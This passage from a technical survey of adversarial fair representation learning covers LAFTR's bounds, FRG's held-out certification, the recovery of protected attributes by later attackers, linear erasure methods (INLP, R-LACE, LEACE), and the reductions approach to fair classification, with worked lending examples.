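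No smaller bound would hold for every vendor, because an adversarial vendor could use h\* itself as a classifier and produce a gap of exactly S(h\*). Statisticians call S(h\*) the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. It is the largest possible difference between the groups in the probability of a "yes" on a yes-or-no test of the representation.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome Y. Its score becomes the sum of its four accuracies, one for each combination of group and outcome, minus 2. The gap to be bounded is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. The same construction applies to each value of Y, with the adversary choosing separately for Y = 0 and Y = 1 whether to copy or invert g, depending on which scores better. The two parts of its score equal the two parts of the gap. For the lender,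 they are 0.20 among applicants who would default and 0 among those who would repay.

The construction uses only the classifier's decisions, the protected attribute and, for equalized odds, the true outcome. Madras and colleagues point out that if the adversary receives only these inputs, the best adversary's score equals the gap of the classifier being trained, so the method amounts to adding that gap to the loss as a penalty. The bound covers other people's classifiers only if the adversary also receives Z.

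The parity bound holds for any task because it does not involve Y, but the equalized-odds bound holds only for the outcome the adversary received in training. For example, a representation can be independent of age among patients with the same mortality risk and still reveal age among patients with the same skin condition. A vendor who uses it to predict skin conditions therefore has no guarantee of equalized odds.

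### Income prediction and ten new tasks

Madras and colleagues first tested LAFTR on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained an encoder against the adversary, froze it, and trained a new classifier, with no fairness term, on its output for unseen data. The networks had a single hidden layer of eight units, and the representation had eight numbers. They varied w₃ from 0.1 to 4 and took the median of seven runs at each value.

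For each of the three fairness criteria, the adversary designed for that criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the remaining fairness gap was small. For demographic parity, the group-normalised loss also did better than log loss in this range. At larger gaps the ranking was inconsistent, which the researchers attribute to unstable adversarial training. The results therefore support matching the loss to the criterion, at least when the gap is small.

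The second experiment tested transfer to new tasks on the Heritage Health dataset, which contains insurance claims and medical records for more than 60,000 patients. The original task was to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, which indicates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero. The protected attribute was whether the patient was over 70. The new tasks were to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for each of ten common groups of conditions.

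Madras and colleagues set w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1, so the encoder learned to reconstruct the records instead of predicting the index. They explain that without the reconstruction term, the adversary would remove everything irrelevant to the original label, including information that new tasks need. Their adversary targeted equalized odds with respect to the Charlson index. They then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary classifier for each new task.

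The table compares LAFTR with four alternatives. The gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. The averages come from the published results for each task.

| Input to the new classifier | Average gap over ten tasks | Tasks with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.26 | 0 |
| Representation from an ordinary network | 0.24 | 1 |
| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty | 0.23 | 1 |
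| Representation trained against an adversary that read only predictions and labels | 0.25 | 1 |
| LAFTR representation | 0.16 | 7 |

The penalty and the adversary that reads predictions both make a network's own predictions fairer, but they hardly improved fairness on new tasks. This is good evidence that the adversary needs to read the representation. Accuracy fell only slightly more with LAFTR's representation than with the others.

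The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's text gives an average reduction of about 20% relative to the original data, while its results for the individual tasks imply about 41%. The reduction also varied widely between groups of conditions. For one, the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.20, and for another only from 0.51 to 0.44, which would still be a serious disparity in medical use. Because the adversary saw the Charlson index and not the new labels, the equalized-odds theorem does not cover any of these ten results, so they are evidence only of how the method behaves in practice.

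### What a trained adversary can certify

The guarantee requires the best possible adversary, h\*, and training may not find it. A trained adversary h scores no higher than h\*. The theorem bounds the vendor's gap by S(h\*), but the gap may exceed S(h). In the single-bit example, an adversary that always guesses A = 0 scores 0, which would seem to certify perfect parity, but a vendor can still create a gap of 37 points.

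Edwards and Storkey had proved a narrower version of the parity bound in 2015. It covers only classifiers in the adversary's class, such as networks of a given shape, and still requires the best adversary in that class. They called it "unrealistic" to expect training to find a global optimum at each step. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking (2022)* likewise warns that a strong opponent may recover bias from a representation trained against a weak one.

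Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, calculated how far a suboptimal adversary's estimate can fall short when fairness is measured by mutual information. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's predictions is at most ℓ, then the information about the group in the representation exceeds the adversary's estimate by at most ℓ. The correction is exact but hard to use, because finding ℓ requires the true probability of each group given the representation, and an owner who knew that would not need to train an adversary.

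Madras and colleagues checked their representation with a new network, which predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy. Always guessing the larger group would have given about 74%, so the representation still contained some information about age.

A second problem is that the encoder learns to defeat the adversary on a finite training sample, so even the best adversary on that sample may underestimate the gap among new people.

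### A statistical test on held-out data

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the sampling problem with a method called FRG, which lets the user choose a maximum parity gap ε and a probability of error δ. FRG is designed to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier built on the representation will have a gap above ε.

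Their starting point is an identity. For a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ and two groups,

Δ = |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A).

To see why, let π be the share of people with A = 1, and let p₁ and p₀ be the positive prediction rates in the two groups. Then the average of ŶA is πp₁, and the average of Ŷ is πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀. The covariance is therefore

πp₁ − π[πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀] = π(1 − π)(p₁ − p₀).

The variance of A is π(1 − π), which cancels and leaves p₁ − p₀. Since Var(A) does not depend on the representation, the adversary that maximises the absolute covariance also finds the largest parity gap.

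The identity is convenient, but it adds no protection beyond LAFTR's bound. If Ŷ is the adversary's guess of the group, p₁ − p₀ is exactly LAFTR's score. The new protection comes from the way FRG uses its data:

1. FRG divides the training data, 90% for learning and 10% for the final test in the experiments.
2. On the larger part, it searches for an informative representation that seems likely to pass the test. This search uses both kinds of second player, an adversary that estimates the gap and a multiplier that prices any excess over ε.
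3. It freezes the representation and trains an adversary on the larger part.
4. It applies this adversary to the held-out part, pairs people from the two groups, and takes the difference between the two predictions in each pair. The average difference is an unbiased estimate of that adversary's gap.
5. It uses Student's t-test to put a confidence interval around the average. If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, FRG returns the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

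Suppose 1,600 pairs give an average difference of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6/√1,600 = 0.015. With δ = 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.025 to 0.075. The representation passes if the user's limit on the gap is 0.08 but fails if it is 0.06. FRG does not try another candidate after a failure, because repeated tests on the same people would eventually pass an unfair representation by luck.

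Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on Adult, Heritage Health and Californian census data. They trained each method 20 times at each setting, with δ = 0.1. FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of trials and returned a representation in at least 90%. LAFTR and three other methods could keep the gap within ε on validation data but often exceeded it on test data for the same task. Most of the six methods failed more often when the new task was to predict the protected attribute. FARE also kept the gap within ε, but its certified bounds were often several times larger than ε.

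These results are strong evidence that a bound estimated during training can be far too optimistic. They are weaker evidence for the exact confidence level, because even zero failures in 20 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

FRG's formal guarantee assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed population, that the sample is large enough for the t-test, and that the adversary is optimal. The last assumption is the one that caused the trouble with LAFTR. The held-out test gives a reliable upper limit on the gap for the adversary that FRG trained, but a better adversary could still reveal a larger gap. FRG makes a good adversary easier to obtain because the representation stays fixed while the final adversary trains. Luo and colleagues also tried theoretical bounds that don't require an optimal adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

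### The global-optimum argument in recent work

Two recent papers still base their fairness theory on a perfect adversary. In *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a network to set individual prices. In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) train one to choose among several treatments for each person, such as drugs or marketing emails. Both papers come from the same group at the University of Delaware, so they do not show a trend across the field.

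They share the earlier argument about log loss, with the two groups weighted equally. By this argument, the representation is independent of the protected attribute at the global optimum, and so is any price or treatment computed from it.

Both papers note that training may not reach this optimum, so both add a direct penalty on group differences in the output. For example, in the pricing model's simulations on a Slovak social network, the groups' average prices still differed by 0.14 to 0.43 after training, although the theory predicts no difference. Average profits were about 10 to 14 per customer.

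In FairITR's experiments, the adversary is only a linear classifier. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 1. Both groups average 0.5, so a linear adversary trained on log loss does no better than guessing. Yet a cut-off of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. FairITR's extra penalty does not fix this, because it also compares only averages.

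FairITR nevertheless reduced measured disparities considerably. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the protected attribute was whether the customer had bought women's merchandise in the previous year. The method that obtained the most website visits chose among three email strategies with a disparity of 0.50, where 0 means both groups receive each option at the same rate and 1 means they never receive the same one. FairITR lowered this to 0.05, while the estimated visit rate fell only from 18.4% to 18.3%. Removing either the adversary or the penalty increased the disparity. Strengthening the penalty reduced it steadily. Giving the adversary more weight also reduced it at first, but then the disparity generally grew again.

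## Protected information that survives adversarial training

Madras and colleagues checked their finished representation by training a new network to recover the protected attribute from it. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) applied the same kind of test to text models whose adversaries had done no better than chance. The new classifiers, called attackers, recovered race, gender and age more often than chance in every case.

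### A new attacker after training ends

Elazar and Goldberg used tweets because they knew of no public text data on credit, insurance or hiring with the labels they needed. The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, which the researchers had removed, and whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels came from an earlier statistical model of location and word use, so they really distinguish African-American English from Standard American English. The gender and age labels came from the public profiles of 436 Twitter users. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would score 50% on every label.

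The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector after each one. Its final vector of 300 numbers went to the main classifier and, through a gradient reversal layer, to the adversary. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets. This was the hardest case for the attacker, because the encoder had learned to hide the attribute in those tweets.

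| Main task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Main-task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Happy and sad tweets were equally common in the two racial groups, so there was no obvious reason for the sentiment model to represent race. An attacker nevertheless recovered race from the model's representations with 64.5% accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 56.0%, still 6 points above chance, even though the adversary's own accuracy of 49.0% suggested that no information about race remained. The development set had 10,000 tweets, which gives a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the excess is not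 noise. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was higher, at 59.7%.

The researchers then tried to strengthen the adversary. They first gave it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300. For gender, the largest version lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%, but for race in the sentiment model, no larger version did better than the original. Next they increased the adversary's weight in the encoder's loss. A fivefold weight lowered the attacker's accuracy on age from 57.3% to 53.2%, but it reduced the sentiment model's accuracy on its main task to chance. Finally they used several adversaries with different random starting weights. With five, attackers recovered race from the sentiment model with 54.8% accuracy and gender with 54.1%. With ten, the sentiment model could not learn its main task.

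Results were less predictable when one racial group wrote most of the happy training tweets and the other wrote most of the sad ones. In this case, attackers recovered race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary, 60.6% with one, 70.8% with two and 58.6% with five. No setting worked best in every case, and none fully removed the leakage.

The gap between adversary and attacker was much wider in a larger model. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT to predict people's professions from short online biographies, against an adversary that guessed gender. The adversary's accuracy ended close to chance, but new classifiers then recovered gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with 97% for a model trained without an adversary.

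### How an encoder can win without removing the information

LAFTR's guarantee requires the best possible adversary, but during training the encoder follows a gradient computed from the adversary's current weights. The encoder therefore learns to defeat that particular adversary, which is easier than removing the protected attribute from the representation.

Suppose the representation has two numbers. Members of group 0 get (−1, 0), members of group 1 get (1, 0), and the adversary has learned to use the first number. The encoder could set that number to zero for everyone, but it could also move the difference to the second number, so that the groups get (0, −1) and (0, 1). Either way, an adversary that uses only the first number can only guess. If it then learns to use the second number, the encoder can move the difference again, and the two can keep cycling like players in matching pennies.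 After training, the encoder is fixed, so a new attacker can be trained for any length of time to find the difference without the encoder moving it.

Another possible explanation is overfitting, in which the encoder removes all protected information from the training tweets but not from others. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. The attackers' accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the encoder had not removed all protected information even from the training tweets.

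The researchers also examined which tweets revealed the writer's group. They trained the sentiment model ten times and compared the tweets that at least nine attackers classified correctly with those on which the attackers split evenly. The words in the first set were rarer. A possible explanation is that a rare word strongly associated with one group appears in few training steps, so the adversary has little opportunity to make the encoder neutralise it, but the comparison shows only a correlation. Most of the leakage came from the LSTM, which combines words, rather than from the vectors for individual words. Attackers scored 59.3% when the word vectors of a leaky model were joined to the LSTM of a better-protected one, and 67.8% when the better-protected model's word vectors were joined to the leaky model's LSTM.

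### New authors and new kinds of text

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) re-examined the gender and age results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They asked whether the attackers had learned general signs of gender and age or only quirks of one collection of tweets. After adversarial training, their gender attacker scored 53.7% on held-out tweets from the original collection and between 48.3% and 52.6% on five other collections, which included tweets, blogs and hotel reviews. The age attacker was also near chance on reviews and social media posts but reached 55.1% on blogs.

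Attackers on the model trained without an adversary generalised just as badly. The age attacker's accuracy fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% or less elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original experiment had not shown a bias that would affect the model's decisions on new text.

This seriously weakens the evidence on gender and age, but the team did not retest race, where the original attacker had done better on unseen tweets than on familiar ones. Their test also measures whether one attacker's rules carry over to other text. Someone with labelled blogs could train a new attacker on them, and it might be more accurate.

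### Adversaries that must differ

Several adversaries help only if they look for different things. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, found that adversaries with different starting weights tend to learn similar features, so a group of them acts much like one. They added a loss that forces the adversaries apart. Each adversary first converts the representation into a hidden vector of its own. If Hᵢ is the matrix of adversary i's hidden vectors for a batch of tweets, the extra loss is

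λ Σ ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of different adversaries,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The loss is zero when every feature that one adversary computes is orthogonal to every feature of the others. It is also zero if the adversaries compute nothing at all, and when λ was too large they did in fact learn too little and fairness got worse.

Han and colleagues tested this on the same kind of tweets, with training data in which 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. The test data were balanced. With three ordinary adversaries, the groups' true positive rates differed by an average of 12.0 percentage points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Requiring the adversaries to differ from one another reduced the gap to 8.4 points and the standard deviation to 1.8.

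Adversaries may also need to be as powerful as the attackers they are meant to stop. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) studies language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It reports that training with five adversaries left less unwanted information for a new classifier to relearn than training with one, and it recommends an adversary at least as complex as the later attacker.

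### Deleting directions from a finished representation

Another approach leaves the encoder alone and edits its output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the representation x. Its weights form a vector w, and its score depends on x only through the inner product w · x.
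2. Replace every x with x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w, which makes w · x zero for everyone.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited vectors, and repeat until no classifier beats chance.

For example, if w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w · x = 10 and w · w = 25. The edit subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with w is zero. The old classifier can no longer predict the attribute, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a new one can often predict it from another direction.

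The first test used vectors from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, for the words most associated with men or with women. A linear classifier initially separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The researchers therefore warn that INLP protects an attribute only from linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

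INLP trains each classifier fully before it deletes a direction, but the best classifier's direction is not always the best one to delete. R-LACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, chooses the deletion by playing a zero-sum game. Both players share one payoff, the loss of a linear classifier with weights θ on the projected vectors Px:

L(θ, P) = average of ℓ(θ · Px, A).

The classifier minimises L over θ, while the eraser maximises it over projections P that delete a fixed number of directions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a sequential counterpart of this game.

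Projections do not form a convex set. For example, averaging a projection that deletes the first coordinate with one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both, which is not a projection. R-LACE allows all such averages, takes alternating gradient steps for the two players, and ends with a matrix close to a true projection. With θ fixed, the log loss is convex in P, but the minimax theorem requires a payoff that is concave for the maximiser. Ravfogel and colleagues' description of the relaxed game as convex-concave therefore seems wrong, and the case for R-LACE rests on its empirical results.

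On the word vectors, deleting one direction with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to about 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20. On BERT's representations of biographies, deleting a single R-LACE direction lowered the accuracy of gender predictions from 99.3% to 52.5% and hardly changed the accuracy of profession predictions, which went from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to lower gender accuracy as much, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%. However, neural networks still recovered gender from the edited word vectors with more than 90% accuracy.

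### Equal group means

The two groups' average representations turn out to determine whether a linear classifier can learn anything. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on these averages protects word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Belrose and colleagues then derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal, in *LEACE* (2023). For two groups, let δ be the difference between their mean vectors, μ the overall mean, and Σ the covariance matrix of the representation, which must be invertible here. The edit is

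r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Before the edit, the group means differ by δ. Substituting δ for x − μ makes the fraction equal 1, so the edit subtracts δ from the difference and leaves zero. LEACE requires no game or gradient training, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

LEACE uses the covariance matrix to preserve more than deletion would. Suppose two features have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, and only the first has different averages in the two groups. Deleting the first feature would equalise the means, but LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second, so someone one unit above average on both features keeps both values.

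If the representation x has the same mean in every group defined by the protected attribute A, no linear classifier can predict A from x with a lower expected loss than the best constant score. This holds when the classifier's score is s = w · x + b and its loss ℓ(s, A) is convex in s, as log loss is.

1. Within group a, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score, because ℓ is convex (Jensen's inequality).
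2. The average score in group a is w · μₐ + b, where μₐ is the group's mean representation.
3. If both groups have mean μ, this average is the same number, c = w · μ + b, in both.
4. The classifier's overall loss is therefore at least the loss from giving everyone the score c.

So no linear classifier has a lower loss than the best constant guess.

A nonlinear attacker can still identify everyone's group. For example, suppose half of group 0 has the representation (1, 1) and half has (−1, −1), while half of group 1 has (1, −1) and half has (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the proof applies. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for everyone in group 0 and −1 for everyone in group 1, so an attacker that multiplies them is always right.

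The same four points show that the proof covers loss but not accuracy. The linear rule "guess group 0 if the two numbers add up to more than 1" misclassifies only (−1, −1), so with equal groups it is 75% accurate. *LEACE* states that every linear classifier satisfies statistical parity after erasure, but this holds for average scores and not for decisions made with a cut-off, as in the earlier example of FairITR's linear adversary.

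Recent tests confirm that nonlinear attackers are a practical problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to face-image representations from four large vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes. On new images, linear attackers reached an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) makes the repair nonlinear by replacing INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks. It moves each representation along the network's gradient, towards the surface where the network cannot distinguish the groups. This defeats the networks used in the repair, but a different attacker may still recover protected information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can both stop every nonlinear attacker and keep the representation useful, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

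### Whether removal is enough for fair outcomes

As explained above, a representation independent of the protected attribute guarantees demographic parity. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, with balanced data, independence also guarantees equalized odds. They show that two sums are equal and then treat the matching terms as equal, which does not follow.

The earlier lender, which picks 50 men carefully and 50 women by lottery, is a counterexample even if half of each sex would repay. Its decisions are statistically independent of sex, but it approves every man who would repay and only about half of the women who would.

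When positive outcomes are more common in one group, demographic parity and equalized odds conflict, as the lending example showed. He et al. prove a similar result for linear scores. If a score's average depends on the outcome but is the same for both groups among people with the same outcome, the groups' overall averages must differ. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so if a linear score's average still depends on the outcome, it must differ between the groups among people with the same outcome.

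An experiment on 19,237 chest X-rays demonstrates the conflict. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. A variant that equalises the means separately within each diagnosis restored the classifier's AUC to 0.865 and left the attacker's at 0.767. Erasing the protected attribute within each outcome therefore looks like the better choice when the attribute is strongly associated with the task. The INLP experiments on fairness had used a similar refinement, training each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

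The conflict may explain a puzzling result in the LEACE experiments. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between women and men across all professions. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. Women's share varies between professions, so erasing gender across the whole dataset can leave differences between women and men within a profession, which a refitted classifier can use.

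### Whether removal is necessary

A classifier can also treat groups similarly while its representation still contains the protected attribute, because it need not use all the information in the representation. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Han and colleagues, which measured how accurately linear attackers could recover race from the last hidden layer and from the model's output. Chance accuracy was 50%.

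| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries that must differ | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 points | 66.6% | 66.2% |

Adversarial training cut the gap by up to three quarters, yet race remained almost as easy to recover from the hidden layer. INLP removed far more information about race but reduced the gap much less. The comparison is not entirely even, because INLP edits fixed vectors while the adversarial methods retrain two layers of the network. Still, it shows that fairness can improve greatly without removing this information. Adversarial training seems to have made the final layer rely less on race, even though the hidden layer still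 contained it.

Other experiments also show only a loose connection between how well gender can be recovered and the gap in true positive rates. In BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, R-LACE lowered the recovery of gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117, well within the variation between runs. The researchers conclude that the relationship is "not clear cut".

How much R-LACE narrows the gap also depends on the data. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, applied it to BERT models for tweets and biographies. The gap fell from 0.267 to 0.142 on tweets, but only from 0.136 to 0.131 on biographies. They compared R-LACE with a method that gives less weight to training examples whose demographic group is easy to predict, without erasing any information. That method lowered the gaps to 0.124 and 0.122, but also lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

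For a single classifier, it is better to measure the gaps in outcomes directly than to infer them from an attacker's accuracy. A data owner who supplies representations to vendors cannot do this and has to rely on attackers. The owner should train several kinds of attacker after the encoder is finished and test them on new data. None of the methods in the table would pass such a test, and Han and colleagues say that none provides meaningful privacy.

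## A learner against an auditor: fairness for many subgroups

When only one classifier's decisions matter, training can use a multiplier player to penalize gaps in outcomes directly. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turned this game into an algorithm that provably approaches an equilibrium. The algorithm suits a handful of groups, but later work extended the game to so many groups that finding the worst-treated one is itself a hard problem.

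### Fair classification as a series of weighted problems

The method of Agarwal and colleagues accepts any fairness criterion that takes the form of linear inequalities on averages:

M μ(h) ≤ c.

Here h is a classifier, μ(h) is a list of averages such as each group's approval rate, the matrix M combines them into comparisons, and c is the permitted slack. Demographic parity for two groups takes four inequalities, because each group's rate must not be too far above or below the overall rate. Equalized odds takes eight, four for each true outcome. The choice of h must not affect which people are counted in each average. This rules out requiring positive predictions to be equally reliable in every group, because who receives a positive prediction depends on the classifier.

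The predictor in this game may choose a randomised classifier Q, a set of models with probabilities, one of which it draws for each decision. The payoff is again the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ vₖ(Q),

where the task loss err(Q) is now the error rate and vₖ(Q) is the violation of inequality k. The multipliers add up to at most B. The error rate and the violations of a mixture are averages over its members, so L is linear in Q as well as in λ. The minimax theorem therefore applies even if the individual classifiers are neural networks.

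The algorithm keeps a running score sₖ for each inequality, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. The multiplier player sets λₖ = B exp(sₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ)).
2. The predictor responds with the single classifier h that minimises L.
3. The multiplier player adds η vₖ(h) to each score, where η is a step size.
4. The algorithm averages all the classifiers so far, and all the multipliers so far. It stops if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by abandoning its average.

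The update in steps 1 and 3 is the exponentiated gradient method. Step 2 is a cost-sensitive classification problem. Each person has one cost for a positive prediction and another for a negative one, and the aim is to minimise the total cost. Many standard learning algorithms can solve such problems at least approximately, and they need no information about the fairness criterion beyond the costs.

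For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, a wrong prediction adds 1 to the loss. Let λₐ be the multiplier for group a's rate being too high minus the multiplier for it being too low, and define λ_b in the same way. A positive prediction then adds λₐ − λ_b to the loss in group a and λ_b − λₐ in group b.

### Two rounds on twenty applicants

Take 20 invented loan applicants, and let the predictor use any rule that depends on sex and income.

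| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 5 | 1 |
| Men, low income | 1 | 3 |
| Women, high income | 2 | 0 |
| Women, low income | 3 | 5 |

The lender wants exact demographic parity. Let B = 1 and η = 3.47, which keeps the arithmetic simple because 0.2η is about ln 2.

In round 1, all the scores are zero, so each of the four multipliers is 1/5 and opposing ones cancel. The predictor therefore only minimises errors, approving the high-income applicants and refusing the others. It makes 5 errors and approves 60% of men and 20% of women. The overall approval rate is 40%, so the men's rate is 0.2 too high and the women's is 0.2 too low.

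**Round 2.** The scores for those two violations rise by ln 2, and the other two scores fall by ln 2. The exponentials are 2, 2, 1/2 and 1/2, and the denominator is 6. The multipliers are 1/3 on each violated inequality and 1/12 on each of the others, for a net 1/4 for men and −1/4 for women. Approving a man now adds an extra 1/2 to the learner's loss, and approving a woman subtracts 1/2.

For the eight low-income women, approval gives a loss of 5 for the defaults minus a reduction of 4, or 1. Refusal gives a loss of 3, so the predictor now approves them. Its other decisions stay the same. For the six high-income men, for example, approval gives a loss of 1 + 3 = 4 and refusal gives a loss of 5. The new rule approves 60% of men and 100% of women, with 7 errors.

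Averaging the two rounds gives a mixture that uses each rule half the time. It approves 60% of both sexes and makes 6 errors on average, an error rate of 30%. The average net multipliers are 1/8 and −1/8, which change the loss from an approval by 1/4. The low-income women then add 3 to the loss whether they are approved or refused, so the predictor cannot gain by changing its strategy. The multiplier player cannot gain either, because no violation remains to penalise. These average strategies are therefore an exact equilibrium, though real data would rarely produce one so quickly.

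### A lottery as the solution

No single rule does as well on these applicants. The only two that satisfy parity are approving everyone, which gets 45% of applicants wrong, and approving no one, which gets 55% wrong. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the best fair deterministic classifier has an error rate of 1/2 and a randomised one has 3/8.

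If the algorithm stops at accuracy ν, the mixture has a training error at most 2ν above that of the best fair mixture and violates no inequality by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. Demographic parity with two groups takes at most 16B² ln 5 / ν² rounds. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the guarantee is a violation of at most about 10 percentage points after at most 26 million rounds. These worst-case bounds are too loose to reassure a lender.

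The experiments are more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets, ranging from 7,918 criminal records in COMPAS to 60,420 people in a Dutch census, and held out a quarter of each for testing. They varied the permitted slack from 0.001 to 0.1. Within statistical uncertainty, the algorithm matched or beat three earlier methods, which reweight the training data, relabel it, or adjust a finished classifier. Disparities usually fell substantially with little loss of accuracy, but error rose more on the Dutch data. Adjusting a finished classifier removed disparities just as well, but it sometimes made more errors, and it needs each person's protected attribute at decision time.

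But a lottery is awkward to use. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, note that randomised classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that the same person may get a different answer on a second attempt. A spammer could defeat a randomised filter by sending hundreds of copies of a message. They also note that people often accept a lottery as fair if they consider its mechanism fair. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports another objection, that naive randomisation picks out people who are merely unlucky, not those whose cases are most uncertain. This objection is weaker in the example above, where the lottery affects only low-income women, whom the available rules cannot tell apart.

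Removing the randomness can bring back the disparity. The standard method, thresholding, gives a positive answer if the mixture would do so more than half the time. In the example, the mixture gives low-income women a positive answer exactly half the time, so thresholding refuses them all and restores the 40-point gap. Hashing instead computes a random-looking number from the applicant's data and compares it with the mixture's probability of a positive answer. Identical applications get identical answers and the group rates stay close to the mixture's, but nearly identical applicants may get different answers. On law school test data, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta found that thresholding shifted their fairness measure by 0.11 and hashing by 0.03. On two other datasets, neither method shifted it by more than 0.03.

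Another option is to keep the multipliers and discard the mixture. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) fixes the multipliers at their average values and trains a final classifier with them. In the lending example, this could return either of the two rules, each with a 40-point gap. Agarwal and colleagues try a grid of multiplier values and keep the best single classifier, which did about as well as the mixture on test data. With four groups, however, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too much computation. Other work keeps the lottery but reduces the number of models in it.

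### Fair by race, fair by sex

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that passes a fairness test on each protected attribute separately but still rejects half the population. Suppose race and sex each have two values and all four combinations are equally common. The classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

| Accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
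|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

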